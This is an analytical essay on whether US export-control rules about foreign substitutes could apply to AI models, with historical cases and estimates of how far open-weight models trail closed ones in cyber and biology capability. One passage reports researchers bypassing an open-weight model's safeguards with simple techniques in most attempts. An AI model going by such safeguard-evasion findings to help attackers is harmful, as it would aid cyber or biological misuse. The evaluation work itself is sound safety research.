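Even without an override, the control would last seven months after an equal substitute appeared, more than twice as long as it had been effective. By then the developer would probably care more about its next model. An agency could set a much shorter deadline for AI, because testers can compare two models without travelling to a foreign factory. They would still need some weeks to learn what each model can do with its safeguards removed.

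### The President's override

If the Secretary finds foreign availability, the President can keep the control by determining that lifting it would harm national security. BIS must then publish the finding, the President's decision, a short statement of the reasons and an estimate of the economic cost. A company can appeal a finding that no substitute exists, but not the President's decision to keep the control.

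The override lasts six months, during which the government has to negotiate with the countries that supply the substitute and try to eliminate it. The President can extend the override by up to twelve months after certifying to Congress that the talks are making progress. If the talks fail, BIS lifts the control. If they succeed, BIS keeps the control but stops requiring licences for exports to the countries that agreed to cooperate.

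For a factory product, an override with a duty to negotiate makes sense because a foreign government can order its manufacturers to stop selling. With AI, even a complete agreement with China would leave the published version of Kimi K3.1 Pro in circulation. Talks could still cover future models, but they would need to happen before the foreign lab publishes them. The 1979 Act also provided for this case by requiring the President to start negotiating promptly whenever a substitute was likely to appear and talks might prevent it.

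Anyone restricting a model could still copy two features of the override. It requires a public reason for continuing a restriction despite a substitute, and it has a final date. For example, an official who believes a restriction is still stopping novices would have to say so, then explain after six months why that was still true.

### Less capable items

Once the government lifts a control because of foreign availability, § 768.10 requires it to lift national-security controls on similar items that are no more capable. Otherwise a company could freely export one machine but would need a licence to export a less capable one.

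This rule would save a lot of work with AI, where a developer may have several older models under the same restriction. But it is safe only if officials rank the models by the ability that justified the control. An older model with a lower general score might be better at biology because its developer trained it on more biological data. A weaker model might also be small enough to run on a laptop, and so useful to people who could not run the substitute. Section 768.10 requires that the similar item not exceed the substitute's American counterpart in any attribute on which the control is based, so officials could keep such a model restricted if they had named the right attributes at the start.

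Finding a substitute for one generation of a product does not stop BIS from controlling the next, more advanced generation. Gonzalez and Koren describe how BIS returned to etching equipment in 2023 and imposed controls on newer, atomically precise machines. These machines were available only from members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls.

### The test's legal standing today

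Congress repealed almost all of the 1979 Act in 2018 and replaced it with the Export Control Reform Act. A transition clause, printed with the US Code's *Effect on other acts*, keeps regulations made under the old Act in force until the government changes or revokes them. Part 768 is one of these regulations and was still in force in June 2026. Its list of controlled countries still includes Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which are now NATO allies.

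The repeal weakened the test's legal basis. The old Act itself prohibited the Secretary from requiring a licence after finding foreign availability. That prohibition now comes from a regulation, which BIS could probably amend or withdraw without Congress's approval.

Part 768 applies only to items that the government controls for national-security reasons, so a control that also rests on foreign-policy grounds can remain in place despite a finding of foreign availability. It exempts certain encryption items, which President Clinton excluded from the test in 1996. It also doesn't cover restrictions that a developer places on its own model. Anyone who wanted to use it to challenge the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models would first have to establish the Commerce Department's legal basis for the order.

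Under the 2018 Act, foreign availability is still a consideration but no longer a rule. The US Code's *Statement of policy* states that controls the United States imposes alone are generally less effective when an item is widely available from foreign sources. It adds that the government should use such unilateral controls only to protect specific security and foreign-policy interests. This gives officials a reason to hesitate, but it gives companies no right to file a claim and sets no deadline for an answer.

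For emerging technologies, a separate provision of the US Code requires officials to consider the technology's development in foreign countries, the effect of controls on its development in the United States, and how well the controls would limit its spread abroad. The government must also propose each control to the relevant international group. If the group has not adopted it after three years, officials decide whether to continue the control alone. Under the amended 1979 Act, a control that the United States maintained alone lasted six months by default.

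In practice, BIS has mostly acted with other countries. Gonzalez and Koren count 47 controls under this provision, of which 46 were multilateral and the other had expired by January 2023. They illustrate the newer approach to substitutes with peptide synthesizers, machines that can make some toxins. BIS knew that British and Swedish companies sold comparable machines, took this as a reason to work with partner governments, and introduced a control in December 2024. This approach can work when a few friendly countries make the substitute, but it will be harder when the supplier is a Chinese AI lab.

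*AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) applies the three factors to AI software and concludes that controls would do little, because open models can be freely copied, closed ones can be stolen, and American labs depend on foreign researchers and sales. Cremean also expects courts to defer to the government on export decisions, which suggests that a developer would struggle to overturn a control just by pointing to a substitute.

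Cremean's case is convincing for models that people can already download. It is weaker for a closed model with no foreign equivalent, because the risk of theft does not make the model available, and a control may still keep most people from using it until a substitute appears. BIS made a similar distinction in its January 2025 rule on model weights, which applied to advanced closed models.

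## Controls on goods available abroad: three cases

The US government has applied the foreign-availability test less consistently than its rules suggest. It lifted export controls on personal computers in 1989 because the Soviet bloc could already get equivalents elsewhere. In 1996 it kept its limits on encryption exports even though foreign companies sold hundreds of encryption products. From 1999 it controlled commercial satellite exports under a separate body of law that did not include the test.

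### Personal computers

Few goods passed the test in its first decade. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (1988), by Congress's auditors, the Commerce Department had started 35 assessments by July 1987 and finished nine, and those nine took 16 months on average. Two of them led Commerce to lift controls, one on saws for cutting silicon wafers and the other on a type of infrared detector. Commerce was reluctant to publish findings that the Defense Department opposed, although the law required it only to consult Defense. Commerce officials told the auditors that Defense often disputed findings that a substitute existed but had never disputed a finding that none did.

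AT-class computers mattered far more than wafer saws. They used the same Intel 80286 chip as IBM's PC/AT, and companies in many countries made compatible versions. On 18 July 1989, Commerce Secretary Robert Mosbacher announced that American companies would no longer need special licences to sell them to non-Communist countries. He also recommended allowing sales to the Soviet bloc, but those sales required the agreement of CoCom, a 17-country group that coordinated controls on trade with Communist states.

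He had good evidence of substitutes. Physics Today's *Removing Controls on PCs Revives Worries on Exports* reports that he counted 70 vendors in 11 countries outside CoCom, and that PCs were reaching the bloc from Taiwan, India, Brazil and China. The Commerce Department also knew of companies assembling PCs inside the bloc, in Hungary and Czechoslovakia.

Defense Secretary Dick Cheney publicly objected the next day, saying the computers would give the Soviets "significant capabilities they do not now possess" (Los Angeles Times, *Cheney Raps Easing of Computer Curbs to Soviets*, 1989). He would have preferred to release less sophisticated ones. Other current and former Pentagon officials warned that the Soviets could link the machines into large networks, which would help their research, logistics and communications.

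Most of this concerned how useful the computers would be to an army, which has little bearing on whether blocking sales of American ones would keep the army from getting them. The point about networks is better, because a large network needs many machines, and a few assembly lines in Hungary don't show that the Soviet forces could get enough. The two departments had no agreed way to settle this. The National Academies' *Report of the Subpanel on Computer Technology* (1991), which examined the decision, criticized the lack of a satisfactory working definition for key terms such as "sufficient quantity", which let each agency interpret them to suit itself. It called the whole procedure "seriously flawed".

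The Pentagon had held its position through an 18-month review. A formal change of policy would have needed its approval, but a finding of foreign availability did not, so Mosbacher issued a finding. President Bush backed him. The final order took effect on 15 August. It went further than the July announcement, adding laptops and a more capable IBM model at the urging of the allies, some of whom wanted to free much more (Lachica, 1989, *U.S. Adds Laptop Computers to Listing Of Products*). Computers with Intel's next chip, the 80386, remained under export controls.

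In June 1990, CoCom lifted controls on many more mass-market computer products. By the time the National Academies' experts reported, Soviet buyers were abandoning domestic machines for Western ones, and the experts expected Soviet industry to become considerably more dependent on foreign suppliers. That dependence gave the West some leverage, which Cheney had left out of his argument, although the Soviet economy was also changing for many other reasons.

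A later decision on computers shows the risk of relying on a substitute that doesn't exist yet. In January 2002, the President more than doubled the speed above which a computer needed a licence for countries such as China and Russia. The justification sent to Congress named ten companies and predicted that machines at the new limit would be widely available by early 2002. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports that when auditors checked in May, only one of the ten, an American company, was making such a machine, and some of the others had no plans to.

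Commerce had not carried out a foreign-availability assessment, because industry had made its case informally, but Commerce insisted that its review had been thorough. The State Department defended the decision on different grounds, arguing that buyers could link smaller computers to get the same power. However, a Defense Department analysis had concluded that linked machines were not comparable.

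### Encryption

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a string of bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A computer that could try every 40-bit key in an hour would need about seven and a half years to try every 56-bit key, and far longer than the age of the universe to try every 128-bit key. American export rules limited key length so that the government could still read messages foreign users encrypted with American products.

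The Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology* describes the early limits on encryption exports, and reports by the Bureau of Export Administration (now BIS) describe the later ones. The rules favoured "recoverable" products, which let an authorised party retrieve the readable text.

| Date of rule | What companies could generally export without an individual licence |
|---|---|
| Before late 1996 | Keys of up to 40 bits |
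| December 1996 | Up to 56 bits for two years, if the company committed to developing recoverable products; recoverable products of any length after one review |
| December 1998 | Up to 56 bits with no such commitment; 128 bits or more for banks, health organisations and online merchants in listed countries |
| January 2000 | Strong encryption after a technical review, with reports after sale; the government could still review sales to foreign governments, militaries and countries of concern |

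Before 1996, the State Department controlled encryption with longer keys as a munition, so the foreign-availability test did not apply. Moving commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's list would have subjected it to the test, but Executive Order 13026, *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (Clinton, 1996), prevented this. President Clinton determined that exports could harm national security even where comparable foreign products "are or appear to be available", and that the government could not discuss the facts about their availability publicly or in court without revealing classified information. The Commerce Secretary could still consider foreign products but never had to lift a control because of them.

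Commerce defended the policy in more detail in the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption (Section 742.15)*, which covers 1998. It argued that American encryption was generally better, that other countries also controlled their exports, and that American companies still dominated the market.

The claim about quality had some support when the policy began. When it announced a joint study with the National Security Agency (NSA), the Department of Commerce (1996) warned that foreign products varied greatly and that some gave less protection than advertised. The claim was harder to defend by June 1999. In *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999) counted 805 foreign products from 35 countries, up from 656 from 29 countries eighteen months earlier, and judged foreign products comparable in quality to American ones on average.

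Americans for Computer Privacy, a coalition that campaigned against the controls, paid for part of this survey. The total also overstates the supply of good substitutes, since the researchers could confirm only that at least 167 of the products used algorithms with keys longer than 56 bits. But someone who wanted to encrypt information needed only one good product, so 167 were more than enough.

The argument about allied controls was weaker than it sounded, because until December 1998 the Wassenaar Arrangement let its members export mass-market encryption software with keys of any length. The Bureau of Export Administration's *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000) itself called this a loophole that the members had needed to close. A government that cites its allies' controls should check that those controls cover the product in question.

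Clinton's appeal to secrecy is harder to dismiss, because proving that a foreign product was weak might have required the government to reveal that the NSA could break it, and the product's users would then have switched to something better. But the order prevented anyone outside the government from testing the claim. A government that restricts an AI model could face the same problem if its evidence included instructions for a weapon. It could let outside experts with security clearances compare the model with available substitutes in private, which would protect the secret while allowing an independent check.

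The government's best argument for the controls, though not the one officials usually made, was that American companies dominated the market for general-purpose software that included encryption. Most people use whatever protection comes with their browser or email program, so weak encryption in those programs could keep much ordinary traffic readable even while careful criminals and foreign governments bought strong products elsewhere. The policy could therefore help intelligence agencies despite the substitutes, but it left millions of innocent people less secure. It was much less convincing as a way to stop the terrorists and drug smugglers whom Commerce named in its reports, because they had the most reason to look for a substitute.

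Commerce denied only 13 of 1,753 licence applications in the 1998 fiscal year and 20 of 1,749 the next. These figures understate the effect of the rules, since a company could avoid applying by selling a weaker product. Commerce and the NSA had already warned in their joint study that the controls might be discouraging American companies from improving the security of their software.

In its 2000 report, Commerce no longer disputed that foreign encryption was widely available. It acknowledged that foreign companies were still developing such products and presented the new policy as a response to the international market. But it still quoted the 1996 order, so the government had relaxed the controls by choice and kept its right to ignore substitutes. The public record doesn't show how much intelligence the controls preserved in the meantime, so nobody outside the government can judge whether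 the delay was worthwhile.

### Satellites and foreign competitors

Commercial communications satellites moved in the opposite direction, from the Commerce Department's list to the State Department's Munitions List, in March 1999. Congress made the change after American satellite companies were accused of helping China improve its rockets while investigating failed launches. The stricter rules also covered parts, so a European company that used a controlled American component needed American permission to launch its satellite from China.

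The French manufacturer Alcatel responded by offering satellites that it advertised as free of controlled American parts, and Chinese rockets launched several of them. Critics in the American industry pointed to its falling share of the world market and argued that the controls had created foreign competitors. In 2013 Congress allowed the President to reverse the transfer. Most commercial satellites returned to Commerce's list the following year, but the ban on sending them to China remained.

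The timing is consistent with the critics' claim, but also with other causes. European companies were building communications satellites with government support before 1999, and the collapse of the telecommunications boom soon afterwards reduced demand everywhere. Market shares are also unreliable evidence in such a small industry. If customers order 20 large satellites in a year, two orders that go to France instead of the United States lower the American share by ten percentage points, whatever the reason.

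Exporters had made the same complaint long before 1999. Wallerstein and Snyder's *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy* describes foreign buyers in the 1980s who replaced American components to avoid American rules, but it calls the evidence "largely anecdotal".

Encryption offers a clearer example. A government advisory group, which Hoffman and colleagues quote, reported that Brokat, a German company that sold software for internet banking, broke into the market because it could offer German banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers. In four years it grew from almost nothing to 250 employees and half of the European market, though encryption brought in no more than a tenth of its revenue. The group included exporters with an interest in looser rules, but its account at least explains how the control helped Brokat win German banks as customers. The satellite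 figures, by contrast, make it plausible that the controls gave Alcatel a selling point, but not that Alcatel would otherwise have failed to compete.

### Which features carry over to AI

The National Academies' experts observed in 1991 that anyone who obtained one copy of a program could easily smuggle it abroad or send it over a network. They concluded that the government should lift controls on software that was already on general sale and tightly control whatever still needed protection. Open-weight models are like software on general sale because anyone can download and copy their weights, which is not true of closed models.

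A hosted model is more like the supercomputers of that period. These came from few suppliers, their use was logged, and they depended on the manufacturer for maintenance, so the experts thought that controls on them could still work. The experts suggested monitoring some exported computers remotely and fitting them with a shut-off mechanism in case the buyer misused them. The host of an AI model can monitor its use and shut off access by default.

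AI is also improving rapidly, as computers were. The limit that defined a supercomputer was 100 million calculations a second, and the experts expected desktop machines to pass it in 1991. Officials would then have had to police tens of thousands of sites instead of a few hundred. The experts favoured a limit that would rise with the technology, for example one covering only a fixed percentage of the most powerful machines.

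A moving limit works when the aim is to stay ahead of a rival army. It works less well for biological weapons, because a model that can help someone make one doesn't become safer when most other models can do the same. For AI, such a limit would save officials from policing models that everyone already has, but it could also hide the growth in total risk described earlier.

Encryption controls affected the many people who kept the default settings, and filters on a popular AI app can likewise affect users who would never look for another model. But weak encryption exposed all of its users to eavesdroppers, whereas a well-designed filter inconveniences only the few whose requests it blocks.

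The older cases are a poor guide to timing. The argument over AT-class computers lasted 18 months, six times the three-month lag that Raschka estimates for open-weight models. If a government took that long over an AI model, several generations of substitutes would appear before it decided. But a restriction that ended promptly when a substitute appeared would cost American companies only a few months of sales, and a foreign competitor would have much less time to build a business than Brokat had.

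The older products also had nothing quite like the safeguards in an AI model. An AT-class computer could do the same work for a Soviet laboratory as for an American school, so the government had to allow or refuse export of the whole machine. Recoverable encryption was the nearest equivalent, since companies could sell it at full strength on condition that an authorised party could recover the contents. Foreign customers distrusted it, and the advisory group found that governments and local competitors were telling these customers that all American encryption had a back door.

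An AI developer can block help with pathogens and leave the rest of the model available, so its restriction burdens ordinary customers far less than the old controls did. But this selective blocking also makes the model harder to compare with a substitute. An attacker may prefer a weaker open-weight model that answers every question to a stronger closed one that refuses the questions that matter, so testers need to compare the help each model would actually give that attacker.

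## Measuring how far open models trail

Anyone planning to restrict a closed model needs to know how long an open-weight equivalent usually takes to appear. Researchers measure both this lag and the score gap, which is the difference in measured capability between the best closed and best open-weight models on a given date.

The speed of progress links the time lag to the score gap. If the best closed models gain one point a month on some scale, an open-weight model eight points behind is eight months behind. If they gain two points a month, it is four months behind. The lag is more useful for deciding how long a restriction can work, and the score gap is more useful for judging how much more an attacker could do today with the closed model.

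### How the ECI combines benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for testing AI models. No benchmark can track progress for long, because newer models eventually get nearly everything right and their scores no longer show which is better. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) call it a mistake to judge all past models on one set of benchmarks, since each benchmark is useful only for models from a particular period.

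The research group Epoch AI deals with this by combining many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The calculation estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model at the same time, choosing the values that best fit all the results. Two models that never took the same benchmark can still get comparable scores, as long as other models took the benchmarks of both.

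The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, uses a simpler version of the same idea. If a model has capability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model solves the task with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model succeeds half the time on a task whose difficulty equals its capability. CAISI scales its published scores so that each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. In May 2026, CAISI gave the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 points and OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5 1,260. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5 has about 14 times DeepSeek's odds of success on the same task. GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93 per cent of the time on a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, and about once in eight attempts on a task that DeepSeek solves once in a hundred.

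The ECI also gives each benchmark a slope, because scores on some tests rise faster with capability than scores on others. The index has no natural zero, so Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. A gap of eight points is therefore 40 per cent of the distance between those two models.

Epoch AI recalculates every score as new results come in, and the gaps between models can change a lot. In its October 2025 table, OpenAI's o3 was about six points below GPT-5. In the May 2026 table, the two were less than three points apart. It is therefore risky to compare gaps from different tables.

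### Working out one lag

Epoch's May 2026 table has enough detail to calculate a lag by hand. On 20 April 2026, Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that scored higher than earlier ones.

| Model | Weights | Released | ECI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Closed | 7 August 2025 | 150.00 | 146.38 to 157.62 |
| GPT-5 Pro | Closed | 7 October 2025 | 150.21 | 146.92 to 157.69 |
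| Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | 18 November 2025 | 153.45 | 150.79 to 161.36 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open | 20 April 2026 | 151.60 | 148.44 to 159.28 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | Closed | 23 April 2026 | 159.35 | 155.79 to 167.47 |

On 23 April, the best closed model scored 159.35 and Kimi K2.6 scored 151.60, a gap of 7.75 points. Three days earlier, the best closed model was GPT-5.4 Pro, with 157.73, and the gap was 6.13 points. The gap grew because the top closed score rose while Kimi K2.6's score stayed the same.

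The lag is measured from the release of the first closed model that scored at least 151.60. GPT-5 Pro fell just short. Gemini 3 Pro passed that level on 18 November 2025, 153 days before Kimi K2.6 came out, so the lag was about five months. Because Kimi K2.6 never matched Gemini 3 Pro, a stricter measure could start from GPT-5 Pro, the newest closed record-holder that Kimi K2.6 beat. That would make the lag almost six and a half months.

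The confidence intervals add much more uncertainty. If Kimi K2.6's true score was at the bottom of its interval, 148.44, and every other score was exactly right, then a closed model, GPT-5, had reached that level by August 2025, and the lag was more than eight months. If its true score was at the top, 159.28, Kimi K2.6 was ahead of every closed model then in the table, and there was no lag.

That range exaggerates the uncertainty, because much of the error is common to all the models. If the index happens to include an unusually hard benchmark, for example, it affects every model tested on it. Epoch allows for this by drawing random samples from its benchmark results, recalculating all the scores for each sample, and comparing the two models within the same sample. An open-weight model needs to win in only 5 per cent of samples to count as having caught up.

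This standard is generous to open-weight models. It makes sense for asking whether these models may already have caught up, but a claim that a good substitute exists needs stronger evidence.

### The published estimates

Epoch repeats this comparison for every day in a period and averages the results. From 1 January to 28 May 2026, the average lag was four months and the average score gap was 8 points (90 per cent confidence interval: 7 to 11). When Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the lag grew to six months.

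Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects the group's other estimates, including some for particular skills and for small models. Two government bodies have published their own. CAISI has tested several Chinese models, most recently in detail in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) looks only at hacking skills in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

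| Date | Source | What the testers compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Epoch AI | Models that fit on a consumer graphics card | A year or less |
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General ability (ECI), average since January 2023 | 3 months (7 points) |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields | 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General ability (ECI), average since January 2026 | 4 months (8 points) |
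| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2, general ability | 6 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2, cyber | 4 months |
| Summer 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2, cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | 7 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | The leading models in general | 3 months |

Most of the rows in this table differ in method, so they don't establish a trend. Epoch's figure rose from three months to four, but the earlier average covers almost three years and the later one five months. CAISI's estimate fell from eight months to six, but the two estimates cover different companies' models. CAISI also compares Chinese models with American ones, which works as a comparison of open-weight with closed models only because the best open-weight models are Chinese.

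AISI gives the best evidence of a trend because it kept a set of 70 tasks unchanged to compare models over time. In its internal tests, open-weight models released between January and September 2025 trailed closed models by six to ten months. In 2026 the lag was four to seven months. The lower figure comes from the 70 tasks, each of which tests a specific skill such as finding a flaw in a website. GLM-5.2 did about as well on them as closed models released four months earlier. The higher figure comes from tests in which models attacked simulated company networks from start to finish. GLM-5.2 got about as far in these as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats this second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks.

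AISI also warned that it could not predict from its figures whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April 2026. By September, Anthropic researchers thought one open-weight model had. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) likens GLM-5.3 to Mythos Preview in its ability to build complete exploits (working attacks on a software flaw) without human help.

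How long this took depends on which dates one counts. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but said it would hold back the weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The end of August, when the weights were due, is between four and five months after Mythos Preview was announced in April, and less than three months after Anthropic released a model of that class to the public in June.

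Barry's estimate of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 is probably consistent with both figures, though it looks inconsistent. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, say GLM-5.3 matches the best closed models of six to seven months before October, which points to March or April, around when Mythos Preview appeared. The lag grows until a better open-weight model comes out, and by October GLM-5.3 had been out for well over a month. Similarly, if no open-weight model stronger than Kimi K2.6 came out before 28 May, the lag had grown from 153 days at Kimi K2.6's release to 191 days by that date.

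A daily average such as Epoch's includes time spent waiting for the next open-weight release. A developer restricting a new model wants a slightly different number, the time from that model's release until an open-weight model first matches it. For a single pair of models, that time can be shorter or longer than the average, and nobody knows it for the newest closed models because no open-weight model has matched them yet.

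The score gap may also have grown even if the lag has not. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, the best closed score rose by about 1.1 points a month. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November, which works out at about 2.2 points a month since April. Recalculated scores may account for part of the difference. If the pace has doubled, a three-month restriction now withholds about twice as much capability as it would have a year ago.

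### What makes the figure too short or too long

Developers don't release everything they build, and Epoch can score only models with enough public results. The best closed models may therefore be better than the best ones in the table, in which case the measured lag is too short. An underestimate would matter little for an attacker choosing among public models, but a great deal for a developer deciding whether to release a strong internal model, because a substitute for that model could take longer than the measured lag to arrive.

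Tuning to benchmarks also makes the lag look shorter than it is. A company can train its models on problems that resemble well-known tests, which raises their scores without making them equally good at other work. Epoch cites evidence that open-weight models do relatively worse on private benchmarks than closed ones do. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about level with closed models released two months earlier on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, but eight months behind on CAISI's own tests, some of which were private. CAISI had committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked the ones that made DeepSeek look bad.

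The same pattern appears in CAISI's results for GLM-5.2. On a public test of fixing software bugs, GLM-5.2 scored 75 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 79. On a private test of rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent and Opus 4.6 scored 60. Tuning may explain the larger gap on the private test, but rewriting a whole program may also call for skills that GLM-5.2 lacks. Either way, someone who looked only at the public test would have thought the two models nearly equal.

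A single estimate of an open model's lag can be far too long for one field and far too short for another, as it would have been for Kimi K3. In July 2026, the model beat the leading American models at building the visible part of websites, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published a week later, describes a test in which the model tried to build exploits for 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's code. It never achieved the most serious outcome, which is running any code the attacker likes on the target machine. The most capable closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

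It is unclear whether open-weight models trail further in cyber skills than in general. Epoch AI's figures suggest that they do, but CAISI found that GLM-5.2 lagged by four months in cyber and six months overall. This may be partly because definitions of "cyber" differ. Epoch built its cyber index from about fifteen benchmarks that mostly measure exploit-building, while AISI's tasks also cover code-breaking and reverse engineering.

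The measured lag also depends on how hard the testers try. Testers who give an open-weight model poor instructions or too little time will underrate it and so overstate the lag. AISI thinks its own tests slightly underestimate open-weight models, because it made no special effort to draw out their best performance. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, scores were 5 to 10 per cent higher with a prompt supplied by Z.ai than without it. Small differences in set-up can also shift results by chance. GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent on the Chrome exploits in CAISI's test and 24 per cent in the joint test two weeks later. That difference is about a third of Kimi K3's eight-point lead over GLM-5.2.

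Testers also usually switch off the outer filters on closed models but leave refusal training in place on open-weight ones. This is fair for comparing raw capability, but it overstates the lag for an attacker, who faces the filters on closed models but can get around the refusal training on open-weight ones. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of attempts with simple techniques, and the same techniques failed against the filtered Claude models.

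The published lag is too short for someone who wants to run a model privately but can't afford the hardware for the largest ones, because they have to wait for a smaller model that does the same job. Epoch found in August 2025 that models for consumer hardware catch up with frontier models within a year. This gives a rough idea of the wait, but both kinds of model have changed a lot since then.

Open-weight models are often cheaper for someone willing to rent. AISI estimates that one long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. About 70 attempts with DeepSeek would therefore cost the same as one with Opus. An attacker who can keep trying may do as well with a weaker model, so tests that give every model the same number of attempts will overstate how far open models trail. However, extra attempts don't help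 with a step that the weaker model can never complete.

The effects don't fully cancel out, and nobody has measured all of them for one model. The evidence is strongest for tuning to benchmarks, with a six-month difference in the DeepSeek case. A lag based on private tests is therefore a better starting point than one based on a developer's own results, even if the private tests cover fewer tasks.

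### Picking a lag for a given harm

A decision-maker who has already named a harm and a type of user can choose a lag in six steps.

1. Find the test closest to the harmful task. For breaking into a company's network, AISI's simulated networks are closer than its single-skill tasks, and both are much closer than the ECI. A general index is a last resort.

2. Decide how well the user needs to do. Kimi K3 completed AISI's 32-step network attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models completed it in six or seven. One in ten may be plenty for a criminal who can try hundreds of poorly defended companies. It is not enough for someone with a single target who will get caught after a failed attempt.

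3. Leave out open-weight models that this user could not run. This matters mostly for people who will only use a home computer.

4. Count from the day this user could have started using the closed model until the day they could use the open-weight one. If the closed model went only to vetted companies, its announcement is the wrong starting date for measuring what criminals had. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights 11 days after its hosted release, and those 11 days matter only for users who need the weights.

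5. Adjust for the known biases, or at least widen the range. If the only figures come from public benchmarks, allow for a longer lag. If the testers left refusal training on or made little effort to get good results from the open-weight model, allow for a shorter one.

6. Choose the end of the range according to which mistake would do more harm. A hospital deciding how quickly to patch its systems should assume the shortest plausible lag. So should a developer who wants to claim that a restriction will give defenders time. Someone who wants to lift a restriction because a substitute exists should test the substitute and not rely on a lag at all.

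Suppose that on 1 March a developer releases a restricted model that is unusually good at breaking into networks, and the main concern is criminals who rent servers. AISI's range of four to seven months is the best available match for this case. On that range, the first open-weight equivalent would appear between 1 July and 1 October, so defenders should plan for July. The developer should test each major open-weight release from spring onwards, because the range is based on only a few models and the next equivalent could arrive earlier.

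The same steps work much less well for biological weapons, because none of these estimates measures how far open models trail in helping someone make one. AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other capabilities. GLM-5.2 scored within five points of Claude Opus 4.8 on CAISI's science tests, but these consist of written questions, and a model that answers them well may still be of little use to a novice whose cell culture keeps dying. A decision-maker worried about biology would have to compare the restricted model directly with the best open-weight one on laboratory tasks.

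## From capability gap to biological risk

A closed model can outscore every open-weight model on a biology test without making anyone better at causing harm. The score measures what the model can answer. For a higher score to lead to more successful misuse, a person has to ask the right questions, tell good answers from bad ones, and then do the physical work. The model's advantage can disappear at any of those steps.

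Researchers have studied this more closely in biology than in other fields. Their trials measure uplift, which is how much using a model improves people's performance. They randomly assign volunteers to work with or without AI, then compare how well the two groups do the same tasks. The two most informative trials used some of the same models but had very different results.

### Novices in a laboratory

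*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far in a physical laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had 39 four-hour sessions. One group of 76 could use the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other 77 had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Nobody taught either group the techniques, and participants could attempt each task as often as they liked.

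The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did (5.2 per cent), compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the AI group's rate to the internet group's was 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI cutting a novice's chance of finishing to about a quarter, or more than doubling it.

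The AI group did better than the internet group on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group. That difference was significant among people who attended nearly every session, but this was one of several comparisons, so the result could be due to chance.

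Because so few people finished, the researchers also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model after the trial. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

This trial was too small to show that AI doesn't help novices. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial does make a very large average effect unlikely, at least for the models of mid-2025.

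### Novices at a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47, who had technical training and could program, did coding tasks either with AI or without it. People working without AI could still search the internet.

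Novices' accuracy rose from about 5 per cent without AI to just over 17 per cent with it, a factor of about 3.4. The headline claim that they were 4.16 times more accurate with AI (interval 2.63 to 6.87) is based on an odds ratio, which makes the effect sound somewhat larger than it was.

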